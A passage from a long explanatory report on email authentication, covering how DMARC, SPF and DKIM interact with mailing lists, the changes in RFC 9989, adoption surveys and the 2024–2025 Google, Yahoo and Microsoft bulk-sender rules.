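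Mailing lists often cause both checks to fail. When a member writes to a discussion list, its software sends a copy to all the other members. The software uses its own return address to collect delivery failures, so SPF does not align with the author's domain. It also commonly adds a subject tag or a footer, which invalidates the author's signature. CircleID's *Yahoo addresses a security problem by breaking every mailing list* (2014) explained that most mail from even the most legitimate lists would fail DMARC for these reasons.

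These failures began to matter much more in early April 2014, when Yahoo published a policy of reject for yahoo.com. AOL followed later that month. Yahoo was responding to criminals who had secretly collected data on who knew whom and used it to send millions of people fraudulent messages in the names of acquaintances with Yahoo accounts. *Yahoo to expand use of strict DMARC policy* (2015) quotes a Yahoo executive as saying that phishing attempts in the name of Yahoo accounts had nearly stopped overnight. This was the company's own claim, and it did not cover fraud sent from other addresses.

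The change also affected people who had no Yahoo account. When a Yahoo user wrote to a mailing list, providers that honoured Yahoo's policy refused the copies addressed to their customers. Martin, Lear and colleagues (2016), in *Interoperability Issues between Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, explain that list software could then wrongly treat those customers' addresses as dead and remove them from the list.

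Mailing-list administrators soon reported the problem. On 9 April, *Yahoo DMARC breakage* (Simes, 2014) confirmed that messages were bouncing on various lists. Simes had begun holding posts from all Yahoo addresses for approval. *Last Call*, a later post to developers of the list software Mailman, said that Yahoo and AOL had used DMARC to unsubscribe "thousands of innocent list members". That number is a critic's rough figure, but Martin and colleagues describe the same mechanism.

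People at the time disagreed about whether Yahoo had understood the consequences. Dave Crocker, one of the editors of the DKIM standard, called the change an informed corporate choice. Sullivan (2014) doubted this, because the DMARC website said that everyone could use the standard and gave no prominent warning about users who post to mailing lists. The risk was already known, however. Keating (2014) pointed to existing guidance on DKIM and mailing lists, and Thomas had written in 2007 that senders who made the stronger declaration should expect receivers to quarantine or delete mail that had passed through lists.

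Grooten (2014), in *Yahoo's DMARC policy wreaks havoc among mailing lists*, speculated that Yahoo had probably decided too few people used mailing lists to outweigh the abuse of its domain. This incentive is plausible, because Yahoo gained protection for its name while much of the disruption fell on list operators and on members who used other providers.

Receivers could limit the damage by using their own judgement. *Executive summary of DMARC issues*, a message to Mailman users in May 2014, reported that Gmail treated the policy as advisory and delivered most list mail that failed. Most other receivers followed the policy. According to the message, people had originally expected banks and similar targets of fraud to use such policies, not large providers of personal email.

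### How lists adapted, and what ARC tried to restore

List operators found ways to pass DMARC, mainly by replacing the author's address in the From line with one in the list's own domain, which the list can sign for. Some lists use a single address for everyone. Others encode the author's address, so that bob@example.com becomes something like bob=example.com@user.somelist.example and replies can still reach Bob. Martin and colleagues warn that such changes can make it harder to reply and may partly defeat the purpose of DMARC, since the address readers see no longer belongs to the author.

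The alternatives have drawbacks too. A mailing list can leave messages untouched so that the signatures stay valid, but its members may want the subject tags and footers. It can refuse posts from domains with strict policies, but the excluded authors may complain that this is unfair. Receivers can keep their own records of trustworthy forwarders and make exceptions for them, but Martin and colleagues note that this is easier for large receivers, which see more forwarded mail and have more resources.

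Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) was an attempt to let lists keep the original From line. A list that uses ARC records whether each message passed authentication on arrival and signs that record along with the outgoing message. Any later forwarder can add its own signed record. The final receiver can then see that Alice's signature was valid when the message reached the list, even though the footer later broke it.

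The receiver still has to decide whether to trust the list, because a dishonest list could record a pass for a message it had forged. ARC also requires adoption by both sides, since it helps only if the list adds the records and the receiver uses them. Herr and Levine report that developers had worked for a decade on ways to keep the original From line, including ARC, but that none had become widely used. By then, rewriting the From line was an established practice.

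### What RFC 9989 changed

RFC 9989 put DMARC on the Internet Engineering Task Force's standards track and represents the organisation's consensus. Its predecessor, RFC 7489, appeared in 2015 as an informational document from outside the organisation's own standards work. Basic checking works as before, but the new version changes how receivers find the right policy and how domain holders test one.

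A receiver needs to know which names belong to the same organisation. Under the old version, it typically consulted a list of public suffixes, such as .com and .co.uk, under which separate organisations register names. Different receivers could use different lists and reach different conclusions. RFC 9989 replaces these lists with a search through the domain name system. For a message from news.mail.bank.example, the receiver looks for a policy record at that name, then at mail.bank.example, and so on upwards. It makes at most eight queries, so that an attacker cannot overload it with very long names.

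The old version also let a domain holder ask receivers to apply its policy to a chosen percentage of failing messages. Receivers rarely did this accurately unless the percentage was 0 or 100. RFC 9989 replaces the percentage with a test setting. A domain holder that has published a reject policy can use this setting to ask receivers to treat failing messages as if the policy were quarantine. The setting can also prompt mailing lists to rewrite the From line. The domain holder can then use the reports it receives to estimate how much of its mail passes through lists that do not rewrite that line.

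Herr and Levine advise against a policy of reject for domains whose users may post to mailing lists. They say a domain holder that still wants one should first use a policy of none for at least a month, then quarantine for equally long, and compare the results. It should also forbid its users to post to mailing lists or warn them that their participation may suffer.

Receivers must not refuse a message solely because it fails and the domain's policy is reject. They should also consider other evidence, such as the domain's usual sending patterns and the message's content. Without such evidence, they must treat the message as if the policy were quarantine, which is close to what Gmail was already doing in 2014. A failing message from a domain that asks for rejection may still be genuine, so the sender's declaration is not conclusive.

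Herr and Levine write that few receivers make allowances for forwarded mail and few organisations consider how their policies affect users who post to lists. They think their advice in the new document is unlikely to change this.

### Why most failures can be genuine

Even a fairly accurate check can raise more false alarms than real ones if forgeries are rare. Trammell (2018), in *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, an expired draft, used this point to explain why optional security protocols spread slowly. If a protection fails by mistake much more often than it stops an attack, the mistakes may cause users more trouble than the attacks would, which gives them a strong reason to turn the protection off. They have even more reason when someone else caused the mistake, because they cannot fix it. Bob cannot repair the bank's signatures, for example, but he loses the bank's messages if his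 provider refuses them.

Suppose a provider receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are forged. All the forgeries fail authentication, but so do 2% of the 999,000 genuine messages, because of forwarding, mailing lists and configuration errors. That adds 19,980 genuine messages to the failures, so only about 4.8% of the 20,980 failing messages are forgeries. If the provider rejected every failing message, it would lose about 20 genuine messages for each forgery it stopped.

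| Share of genuine messages that fail | Genuine messages that fail | Forgeries as a share of all failures |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 19,980 | 4.8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 99% |

The last row corresponds to a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. Trammell cites Axelsson's study of systems that detect intruders on computer networks, which found that the rate must be about that low for alarms to be worth investigating. The right rate for email depends on how much harm a delivered forgery does compared with a lost genuine message. In the 2% case, refusing every message that fails would still be worthwhile if the forgery did more than about 20 times as much harm. That could be true of a message that tricks someone into sending money to a criminal, but it is unlikely for most spam.

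Averages can also hide large differences between domains. Suppose all 1,000 forgeries use the name of one bank, which also sends 99,000 of the genuine messages. The bank has audited its systems and does not post to mailing lists, so only 99 of its genuine messages (0.1%) fail. Forgeries then make up 91% of the 1,099 failures in the bank's name. A policy record lets the bank ask for strict treatment of its own mail without asking the provider to treat everyone else's the same way. A domain with millions of ordinary users, like yahoo.com, is a harder case because it may attract many forgeries and also send a lot of genuine mail that fails.

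Trammell's examples fit the argument but do not prove it. About 15% of the networks at the internet's core were then using origin authentication to check routes. Two thirds of those gave failing routes a lower preference instead of rejecting them, which suggests operators were worried about mistakes. But Trammell did not measure how often false alarms and attacks occurred, and also blamed early adopters' weak incentives.

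In email, DMARC reports can reduce false alarms by helping domain holders find and repair faulty systems before they ask receivers to act on failures. This work takes time and skill, and the standard does not force domain holders to finish it. A domain holder who stays at a policy of "none" has published a record but has not asked receivers to refuse mail that fails the DMARC check, so receivers still have little basis for treating an unsigned message from that domain as a forgery.

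## Email authentication while it was voluntary for most senders

For most of the two decades before 2024, senders could choose whether to publish a DMARC policy at all. Some public bodies were exceptions, such as the US federal agencies covered by a 2017 directive. Most surveys count a domain as an adopter even if its policy is "none", and a count of published records doesn't show whether receivers checked them or what they did with mail that failed.

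### Rival proposals and a merger

In 2003 several engineers proposed that each domain list the machines allowed to send its mail. Meng Weng Wong, who ran the email-forwarding company Pobox, combined two of their proposals into what became SPF. Microsoft announced a similar design in early 2004 and soon merged it with SPF under the name Sender ID.

SPF and Sender ID used nearly the same records to check different addresses. SPF checked the envelope sender, while Sender ID checked an address from the message's headers, usually the one in the From line. Sender ID's choice was closer to what readers needed. But receivers using Sender ID also relied on records that domain holders had published for SPF, so genuine mail could fail a check its sender had never prepared for.

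A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force tried to agree on one design but closed in September 2004 without doing so. Microsoft had applied for patents covering part of Sender ID, and free-software organisations, including the Apache Software Foundation and Debian, rejected Microsoft's licence terms. In 2006 the Task Force published both Sender ID and SPF as experiments. By 2012 it had concluded that SPF was far more widely used.

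Sender ID had a sponsor, Microsoft, of the kind Katz and Shapiro studied. But Microsoft's ownership was also an obstacle, because much of the internet's mail passed through free software whose developers would not accept the company's terms.

Yahoo developed an email-signing system called DomainKeys, and Cisco developed one called Identified Internet Mail. The companies combined them as DKIM in 2005, so senders and receivers never had to choose between two rival signature standards backed by large firms. The Task Force published the first version of the standard in 2007.

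### Private agreements and the launch of DMARC

Companies that criminals often impersonated had reason to act before everyone else was ready. Criminals used PayPal's name, for example, to trick customers into giving away their passwords. In 2007 PayPal and its owner at the time, eBay, arranged for Yahoo Mail to block messages in their names that lacked a valid signature. Gmail started doing the same in 2008. Before the blocking began, PayPal and eBay had to make sure their own systems signed everything they sent.

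Under these agreements, a missing signature became good evidence of forgery, because the mailbox provider knew that the sender signed all its mail. The two sides also did not have to wait for many others to adopt signing. A single agreement between PayPal and a mailbox provider could protect millions of PayPal's customers and let the provider block a common fraud.

However, the method was hard to extend to other companies. To cover 50 mailbox providers, 1,000 companies would need 50,000 agreements. With a public policy record, each company publishes once and each provider sets up its checks once, for a total of 1,050 tasks. Small companies gain the most, since a large provider has little reason to negotiate with them.

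An early attempt at such a record, Author Domain Signing Practices (ADSP), let domain holders declare that they signed all their mail. It followed from requirements that Thomas set out in 2007. The attempt failed, and the Task Force retired ADSP in 2013 (Hu and Wang, 2018, *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks*).

Fifteen companies announced DMARC in January 2012. They included the mailbox providers Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL, and senders such as PayPal, Bank of America and Facebook. A company that published a DMARC policy could therefore expect several of the largest providers to check it. That may help explain why DMARC survived and ADSP did not, but DMARC also had practical advantages, since it accepted a pass from either SPF or DKIM and its reports helped senders find their mistakes.

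The arrangement also gave a small group of companies influence over everyone's mail. In *Agentic AI*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) make the related complaint that M3AAWG, an industry forum on email delivery, set standards in a process closed to outsiders. They say spam filtering improved substantially while people outside the industry lost the organised means to challenge how it worked. Their complaint is about who made the decisions and does not imply that the technical choices were bad.

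### What domain holders published

Researchers can count SPF and DMARC records by looking them up in the domain name system. This method does not work for DKIM, because each public key is stored under a name that includes a selector, a label that outsiders learn only from a signed message. Surveys of domains therefore provide much less information about the use of DKIM than about the other two standards.

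*Security by Any Other Name* (Foster, Larson and colleagues, 2015) found SPF records at 40% of the million most popular domains and DMARC records at 1.1%, according to *End-to-End Measurements of Email Spoofing Attacks* (Hu and Wang, 2018). Hu and Wang ran a similar scan in January 2018 and found valid SPF records at 44.9% of domains and valid DMARC records at 5.1%. Another 4% or so had SPF records that did not work, often because of formatting errors or because the domain had published two records where the standard allows only one.

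Of the 50,619 valid DMARC records in January 2018, 78% had a policy of "none", which does not ask receivers to act. The other 22%, or 1.1% of the million domains, requested quarantine or rejection. *From Matrix to Metrics* (Länge, Ballreich and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tatang's *The Evolution of DNS based Email Authentication* (2021) still found "none" in almost 75% of records. It also cites work by Ashiq and colleagues in which only about 35% to 55% of domains with DMARC had turned on reports. A domain with a policy of "none" and no reports gets neither protection nor the information it would need to move to a stricter policy.

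Results also depend heavily on which domains researchers examine. The *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022) covered 251 million domains and found SPF records on 31% of them. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025, first presented in 2023) found SPF records on 56.5% of 12 million domains and 60.2% of the million most popular.

| Study | Domains examined | Share with an SPF record |
|---|---|---:|
| Foster and colleagues, 2015 | Most popular million | 40% |
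| Hu and Wang, January 2018 | Most popular million | 49% (45% valid) |
| *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse*, 2022 | 251 million | 31% |
| *Lazy Gatekeepers*, first presented in 2023 | 12 million | 57% |
| *Lazy Gatekeepers*, first presented in 2023 | Most popular million | 60% |

The drop to 31% in the table therefore reflects a much broader sample and does not mean that anyone abandoned SPF. Many registered domains never send mail, and their owners may see no reason to publish anything. Those who do publish have an easy task, because they have no forgotten mail systems to track down and no genuine messages to lose. *Lazy Gatekeepers* found SPF records at 10.4% of the domains that named no server for receiving mail, and just over half of these records allowed no machine to send mail for the domain.

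This may be why strict DMARC policies look more common in the larger sample. In the study of 251 million domains, about 50% of those with a DMARC record had a policy of "none", compared with about 75% in Tatang's study. Part of the apparent progress in enforcement could come from domains that send little or no mail.

### What receivers checked and what they delivered

Large receivers adopted authentication earlier than most senders did. *Neither Snow Nor Rain Nor MITM* (Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues, 2015) combined a scan of the million most popular domains with over a year of data on Gmail's connections to other mail servers. It found that the top mailbox providers, such as Gmail, Yahoo and Outlook, all authenticated messages, but that authentication was not yet widespread among more than 700,000 other servers.

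Hu and Wang opened accounts at 35 popular email services and sent mail to them from their own domain to see which of its authentication records each service looked up. Sixteen services checked SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Another 15 checked SPF, and in most cases DKIM, but not DMARC. The other four checked none of the three.

Hu and Wang then sent each service 1,500 forged messages, 52,500 in all, between December 2017 and January 2018. The forged sender addresses used 30 real domains, of which ten had no authentication records, ten had SPF or DKIM with a policy of "none", and ten had a policy of "reject". Every service except Hotmail put at least one forgery in the inbox. Averaging their results for each service shows how senders' and receivers' choices combined.

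| What the service checked | Forged domain has no records | Policy of "none" | Policy of "reject" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | 60% | 45% | 13% |
| SPF or DKIM, but not DMARC | about 50% | 37% | 28% |
| Nothing | 94% | 95% | 94% |

*Share of forged messages that reached the inbox*

A policy of "reject" cut the share of forgeries reaching the inbox from 60% to 13% at services that checked everything, but made no difference at services that checked nothing. Gmail put 93% of the forgeries in the inbox when the domain had no records, 66% when its policy was "none", and 0% when its policy was "reject".

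Across all forged messages, however, checking DMARC seemed to make almost no difference. Services that checked all three standards delivered 39.0% of the forgeries to the inbox, and those that ignored DMARC delivered 39.3%. Two thirds of the forgeries used domains whose owners had not asked for any action. The services that checked DMARC let more of these through, possibly because their spam filters differed in other ways, and this cancelled out their advantage against forgeries of domains with strict policies.

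Some services checked a domain's DMARC policy but still delivered forged mail. Of the 16 that checked DMARC, ten kept every message forged from a domain with a "reject" policy out of the inbox, counting two versions of Gmail separately. The other six delivered between 7% and 64% of these messages to the inbox. Länge and colleagues cite a later study by Blechschmidt and Stock, which found that 37 of 47 email providers had their own DMARC records but often did not enforce DMARC.

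These percentages do not estimate how much real phishing reached people, because Hu and Wang used mostly harmless content and sent each service only one message every ten minutes, so that spam filters would have little to react to besides the forged sender. In 2018, only 1.1% of the million domains requested enforcement and 16 of the 35 services checked for such requests, so both conditions held in about 0.5% of the possible pairings of domain and service. The share of real mail covered could have been much larger, because popular domains send more mail and more often had DMARC records.

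### What nine administrators said

Hu, Peng and Wang (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Adoption of Anti-Spoofing Protocols in Email Systems*, asked email administrators why adoption was so slow. They contacted those of the 4,000 most popular domains and recruited nine. Seven answered open questions in writing, and two gave interviews of 45 to 60 minutes. Three of the nine worked at universities and two at advertising services. The others ran email for a payment company, a web host, an online community and an organisation that wanted to stay anonymous.

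Nine people are too few to show how common a view was, and those who agreed to talk may have cared more about the subject than those who did not. Hu and colleagues present the results as qualitative. The answers are still useful for finding reasons that a scan of records would miss.

The researchers also examined the mail systems of eight participants. Seven checked incoming mail against all three standards, but only three published both SPF and DMARC records for their own mail. One university administrator said that an email provider has a reason to check other people's records but little reason to publish its own. Checking protects the provider's customers, whereas publishing mainly protects the customers of other providers. The publisher gets a better reputation in return, which Hu and colleagues call a relatively vague benefit.

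Another administrator at the same university, whose department published neither record, said that the industry had not yet settled on these standards and that too few others had adopted them for publishing the records to be worth the trouble.

Other reasons had little to do with how many people had adopted. Three participants mentioned the need to coordinate with whoever controlled their DNS records. An administrator at a second university complained that DKIM signatures could break when software merely rewrapped the lines of a message. The same administrator said departments in large organisations often buy email marketing tools without telling the central computing staff, who must find every such tool before they can safely enforce a policy. An administrator at one of the advertising services thought domain holders were afraid of forgetting something and having their own mail rejected.

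The payment company's administrator disagreed that deployment was difficult, saying that many people believed DKIM was hard and did not understand how easy DMARC was to deploy. If so, some organisations did not adopt the standards because they overestimated the difficulty. A payment company may also find the work easier than a university does, because it has a strong motive to fund it and can more closely control who sends mail in its name.

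Hu and colleagues used the answers to modify Ozment and Schechter's model. In their version, for domains that handle email, the benefit of adopting rises and the cost falls as others adopt, because fewer incoming messages come from senders who have published no records. For domains that host no email service, such as office.com, they treated both as constant, since the owner benefits from stopping forgeries in its name regardless of how many other domains publish records.

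### Brand protection, delivery and other adopters

The evidence for brand protection is the strongest of the three. PayPal and eBay took on the work before there was a public way to request enforcement. In January 2018, 41% of the 1,000 most popular domains had DMARC records, eight times the rate for the top million, and 73% had SPF records, compared with 45% of the top million. Two of the administrators also said that banks, social networks and similar services had good reason to publish records because they wanted to prevent impersonation and protect their reputations.

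Popularity is an imperfect measure of that motive. The most visited sites usually have larger technical staffs, and they send more mail, so they would care more about getting it delivered. Comparing companies of equal size that criminals impersonate more or less often would separate these explanations better than ranking sites by popularity.

Better delivery is a plausible motive for publishing records, particularly SPF records, since most of the services Hu and Wang tested in 2018 looked them up. But Hu and Wang sent only forged messages, so their experiment does not show whether publishing a record helped genuine mail reach the inbox. The administrators named preventing impersonation and keeping a good reputation as the benefits of publishing.

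The effect of the number of other adopters is harder to assess because senders and receivers depend on different groups. A company that publishes a DMARC record benefits when more receivers check it, not when more companies publish. By 2015 the largest mailbox providers were already authenticating mail, so a company whose customers used those providers could get much of the available protection immediately. Yet about 95% of popular domains still had no valid DMARC record in 2018, so a shortage of receivers is unlikely to have been the main obstacle for most of them. The risk of losing genuine mail and the small benefit to companies that criminals seldom impersonated are better explanations.

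The department that was waiting for others could still have had a sensible reason. If receivers became less tolerant of unauthenticated mail as more senders adopted authentication, staying out would become a greater disadvantage. In 2018 that was still only a possibility for a sender with no authentication records, because the services that checked all three standards put 60% of even forged messages from such domains in the inbox.

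Receivers benefit more from checking when more senders publish records. Even so, 31 of the 35 services checked SPF or DKIM when fewer than half of popular domains had a valid SPF record. A large mailbox provider can spread the cost of checking over millions of accounts, and the senders criminals most want to impersonate were more likely than average to have published records. Checking may therefore be worthwhile for such a provider even when so few senders publish that a small organisation would gain almost nothing from it.

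### Steady growth or a threshold

The scans show that SPF adoption grew gradually during these years. If it had crossed a single adoption threshold, growth should have accelerated sharply even without a new rule or a large fall in cost. Among the million most popular domains, the share with SPF rose from 40% in 2015 to 45% in January 2018, or roughly 2 percentage points a year. Counting invalid records, the share then rose from 49% to 60% over about five years, a similar pace. Among domains with a server for receiving mail, it rose from 60% to 79%, which is faster but still gradual.

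A few scans cannot rule out a burst of growth between them, and the list of popular domains changes over time. SPF adoption could also have passed a threshold before 2015, but in the simple version of Ozment and Schechter's model, where all users face the same benefit and cost, everyone else should then have adopted it quickly. Slow growth fits better with organisations that have different thresholds, or that would already benefit from adopting SPF but have not got round to it.

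DMARC grew much faster in relative terms, from 1.1% in 2015 to 5.1% less than three years later. But that is only 4 percentage points, and almost any process that starts near zero can produce such a ratio. A study cited by Länge and colleagues found that by 2025 about half of the top million domains had DMARC records, though fewer than 20% had a policy of quarantine or reject. That rise cannot show whether voluntary adoption ever became self-sustaining, because Google and Yahoo announced in October 2023 that they would require DMARC from anyone sending their users 5,000 or more messages a day.

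## Requirements by mailbox providers and governments

Google is a dominant receiver, a verifier that handles so much traffic that signers cannot do without access to it. Once such a receiver says it will refuse unauthenticated mail, each sender weighs the work of adopting authentication against the loss of that receiver's users. How many other senders have adopted it then matters much less.

### How refusal changes a sender's calculation

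In Ozment and Schechter's model, a user adopts when the benefit B(x), which depends on the share x of users who have adopted, exceeds the cost c. A sender that faces a dominant receiver also loses mail by staying out, so it adopts when

B(x) + r × q × V > c,

where V is the value to the sender of all its mail, r is the share of that mail that goes to the dominant receiver, and q is the share of unauthenticated messages that the receiver refuses.

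In the earlier example, with a cost of 1.5 and a benefit that rises in a straight line to 3, the adoption threshold was 50%. Suppose a shop's mail is worth 10 to it and 40% of that mail goes to one provider. If the provider refuses half of the shop's unauthenticated messages, the shop loses 2 by not adopting. That is more than the cost of adopting, so the shop will adopt even if nobody else has. If the provider refuses only a tenth, the shop loses 0.4, and the threshold falls to about 37%.

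Refusing mail also hurts the receiver, because its own users miss messages they wanted. A provider can limit this harm in three ways, all of which Google and Yahoo used. It can apply the rule only to large senders, which are fewer and more likely to have staff who can fix their systems. It can introduce the rule at the same time as a competitor, so that users have less reason to switch. It can also refuse very little mail at first and more as senders comply, so that it never rejects much genuine mail.

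### The bulk-sender rules of 2024 and 2025

Kumaran (2023) announced Google's rules in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* on 3 October 2023 and quoted a Yahoo director who promised to help make them an industry standard. Google had taken a smaller step in 2022, when it began requiring some form of authentication for all mail sent to Gmail addresses.

Google's *Email sender guidelines* now require everyone who sends email to personal Gmail accounts to use SPF or DKIM, send over an encrypted connection and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Bulk senders must use both SPF and DKIM, publish a DMARC record and align the domain in the From line with at least one of the two. Their marketing messages must also let readers unsubscribe with one click.

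Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as one that sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, counting all subdomains together. A sender that does so once remains a bulk sender permanently, so a charity that emails 5,000 Gmail users every December has to comply all year. The rules do not cover mail to Google Workspace accounts, the paid accounts that businesses and other organisations use.

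The figure of 5,000 is Google's. Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* sets out nearly the same requirements, but Yahoo declines to name a volume in its *FAQs* and defines a bulk sender only as one that sends a "significant volume of mail". Yahoo also counts forged messages towards that volume, so a small firm could fall under the rule because criminals send a lot of mail in its name. Yahoo advises such a firm to publish a policy of quarantine or reject.

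Microsoft followed on 2 April 2025 with rules for its consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail, and gave senders until 5 May to comply. In the announcement, later reposted as *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders*, Microsoft said it was starting with large senders because they have a broader effect on the safety of its users' inboxes.

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
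| Start | February 2024 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
| Bulk sender | About 5,000 messages in 24 hours | No published figure | More than 5,000 messages a day |
| Proof required | SPF and DKIM, at least one aligned | SPF and DKIM, at least one aligned | SPF and DKIM, at least one aligned |
| Weakest DMARC policy allowed | None | None | None |

Google phased in the penalties. According to its May 2024 account, bulk senders first received temporary errors on a small portion of the messages that broke the rules. Sending software normally retries after a temporary error, so those messages arrived late but were not lost. Google began rejecting some messages outright in April 2024. It would not act on a missing DMARC record until June at the earliest.

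In November 2025 Google increased both temporary and permanent rejections, but its requirements stayed much the same. It still treats a missing DMARC record more leniently than a failed check. If a bulk sender's messages fail SPF or DKIM, Google may reject them or send them to the spam folder. For a missing DMARC record, the only penalty in Google's table is the loss of help with delivery problems. The same page also lists a temporary error for a missing record, which may delay the sender's mail, but no permanent rejection.

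Google has relaxed its rules for messages that arrive through forwarding or mailing lists. These messages never had to meet the alignment requirement, but in May 2024 Google required them to carry ARC records. Google's current FAQ still exempts them from alignment and no longer mentions ARC, which few receivers or mailing lists had adopted.

Microsoft first planned to send failing messages to the junk folder and start rejecting them at a later, unannounced date. On 29 April, six days before the rules took effect, Puneeth (2025) added a note to *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* saying that this plan had changed. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com*, a help page for senders, describes outright rejection. Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* still describes the junk folder as the first step, so senders cannot tell from Microsoft's own pages which to expect.

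### What changed after the rules, and whether they caused it

The largest measured change is in the number of unauthenticated messages. In *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*, Valimail, which sells email authentication, cites figures that Google released and Forbes reported. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and senders sent 265 billion fewer of them in 2024. If both figures describe the same change, senders had previously sent about 408 billion a year. Kumaran had reported a 75% fall after the 2022 rule. If the 65% fall started from that lower level, less than a tenth of the original volume remained.

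These figures do not separate senders that began authenticating their mail from those that gave up sending it because Gmail refused it. Some of those that gave up were presumably spammers, so the total may overstate how many honest senders began authenticating.

The number of domains with DMARC records also rose quickly. Red Sift (2024), another vendor, found at the end of January 2024 that 91% of the world's domains had no DMARC record. By 1 March it had counted nearly 800,000 more records than on 1 January. Valimail reported 2.5 million domains over almost the same period, but it counted domains that had adopted any form of email authentication.

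A longer series shows the same jump in the number of DMARC records when the 2024 rules arrived. *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (Berezin, 2026) used daily snapshots of the domain name system, covering the million most popular domains and going back to 2016. The snapshots come from OpenINTEL, a measurement project run by the University of Twente and two Dutch network organisations.

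Adoption had been growing for years, so the timing alone does not prove that the rules caused the surge. The policies that new adopters published are stronger evidence. AutoSPF's *Google & Yahoo's Bulk Sender Mandate* quotes another vendor, dmarcian, as finding that the "vast majority" of domains that joined in the surge stayed at a policy of none, the minimum that the rules required. If a growing fear of fraud had been the main reason, more of them would probably have asked receivers to block forgeries.

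Adopters also cite the rules as a reason. MediaPost's *Discovering DMARC* reports a survey by EasyDMARC in which 77% of senders that had adopted DMARC in the previous year said that Google and Yahoo had influenced them directly or indirectly. "Indirectly" could include many kinds of influence, and EasyDMARC sells DMARC services, so it has an interest in the result. Still, the answers are consistent with the timing of adoption and the kind of record adopters published.

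A better test would compare senders just above 5,000 messages a day with senders just below. If only those above the limit adopted faster after February 2024, the rules would be the likely cause. Outsiders cannot run this test because public records do not show how much mail a domain sends. The records also do not show how many new adopters were under the limit and acted out of caution, or because a company that sends their mail told them to. The rules probably caused most of the surge in early 2024, but it is much less certain how much they contributed to the longer rise from 5% of the top million in 2018 to about half in 2025.

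### Why many domains stop at monitoring

Google, Yahoo, and Microsoft all accept a policy of none from bulk senders, though Microsoft recommends reject. A sender therefore avoids refusal by publishing the weakest policy and gains nothing further from these rules by publishing a stricter one.

Suppose a shop can authenticate its main mail system and publish a policy of "none" at a cost of 0.5, which saves it from losing mail worth 2. Moving to "reject" would cost another 1 in audits and lost mail. If protection against forgery is worth only 0.6 to the shop, it will take the first step but not the second. A tougher penalty for having no record would not change that.

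Many domain holders seem to have done only what was necessary. Berezin found 58,064 domains with the same short record, which sets a policy of none and contains nothing else. Another 32,682 had the same text without the final semicolon. Together they make up about a fifth of all the DMARC records in his data. None of these domain holders requested reports.

Domains that ask for reports seem more likely to move to enforcement. Länge and colleagues checked the 100,000 most popular domains every day from April to December 2025. Nearly 63% of the domains that newly published a valid record started at a level that gave recipients no protection, and half of these had no reporting address. Among domains already at that level in April, about 10% of those with a reporting address moved to quarantine or reject by the most common routes, compared with about 3% of those without one. An organisation that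 asks for reports may already intend to enforce, so the reports need not be the cause.

Berezin concludes that the 2024 rules failed to move domains from publishing to enforcing. His most direct evidence is that the enforcing share of DMARC domains fell by 0.44 percentage points in thirty days, but that period is too short to establish whether the rules failed. The share rose from 22% in Hu and Wang's scan of January 2018 to 46.9% in Berezin's snapshot of July 2026. The two studies used different lists and slightly different definitions, but these differences are unlikely to explain a doubling.

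A rush of minimal records can also lower the share of publishing domains that enforce, even as the number that enforce grows. If 50 of 100 publishing domains enforce, and another 50 start publishing but only 10 of them enforce, the share drops from 50% to 40% although ten more domains are protected. The rules may even have helped some owners towards enforcement by getting them to take the first step. Most owners have not gone further yet, and the rules set no deadline for doing so.

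The low minimum makes more sense given what the providers want. Kumaran complained that attackers could hide among bulk senders with badly configured systems, and wanted people to be able to rely on an email's source. Alignment achieves much of that under any policy, because it lets a provider attach complaints and a reputation to the domain in the From line. Requiring a reject policy would do more for the domain's owner, but it would also break a lot of mail sent through mailing lists. The providers are stricter with their own domains. Google announced a quarantine policy for gmail.com in its guidelines, and Yahoo has had a reject policy since 2014.

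A policy of none may also give some protection at these providers. Microsoft expects every message sent in the name of a high-volume domain to pass DMARC, whatever the domain's policy. Applied strictly, that rule would stop forgeries too. Google, by contrast, says the domain's own policy generally determines what happens to a message that fails. Hu and Wang ran their experiment with forged messages six years before the rules, and repeating it could show how much difference this makes.

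### How many domains publish and enforce

In recent surveys, the share of domains with a DMARC record ranges from 30% to 71%, mostly because the surveys cover different sets of domains.

Chenard, who heads the email authentication company Palisade, reports a scan of leading web domains on 14 August 2026 in *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience*. DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) covers almost 5.5 million domains, and its *Google, Yahoo, and Microsoft DMARC Requirements* (2026) gives the share of domains with a DMARC policy of "reject". *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) covers 129 organisations.

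| Source | Date | Domains examined | Publish DMARC | Enforce, as share of publishers | Enforce, as share of all |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Länge and colleagues | April 2025 | Top 100,000 | 56% | 47% | 26% |
| Chenard | August 2026 | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 58% | 64% | 37% |
| Berezin | July 2026 | Top million | 46% | 47% | 22% |
| DMARCguard | February 2026 | 5.5 million | 30% | 20% (reject only) | 6% (reject only) |
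| *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* | March 2026 | 129 organisations | 71% | 56% | 40% |

*Some shares follow by arithmetic from the published figures. The enforcing share for Länge and colleagues is of valid records.*

The publishing figures are consistent with each other. Publication becomes rarer further down the list, as *Lazy Gatekeepers* had already found in 2023. If 58% of the top 100,000 domains have a record and 46% of the top million do, the other 900,000 must average about 44%. By the same arithmetic, the 4.5 million domains below the top million must average about 27%. These are rough estimates because the scans took place months apart.

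The share also depends on whether the base includes domains that don't receive mail. About 659,000 of the top million domains name a server for receiving it. If all the domains Berezin found publishing a record were among them, the share would be 70% instead of 46%. A domain that handles no mail still needs a record to stop others from forging its name, but without one its owner doesn't risk losing messages under Google's rules.

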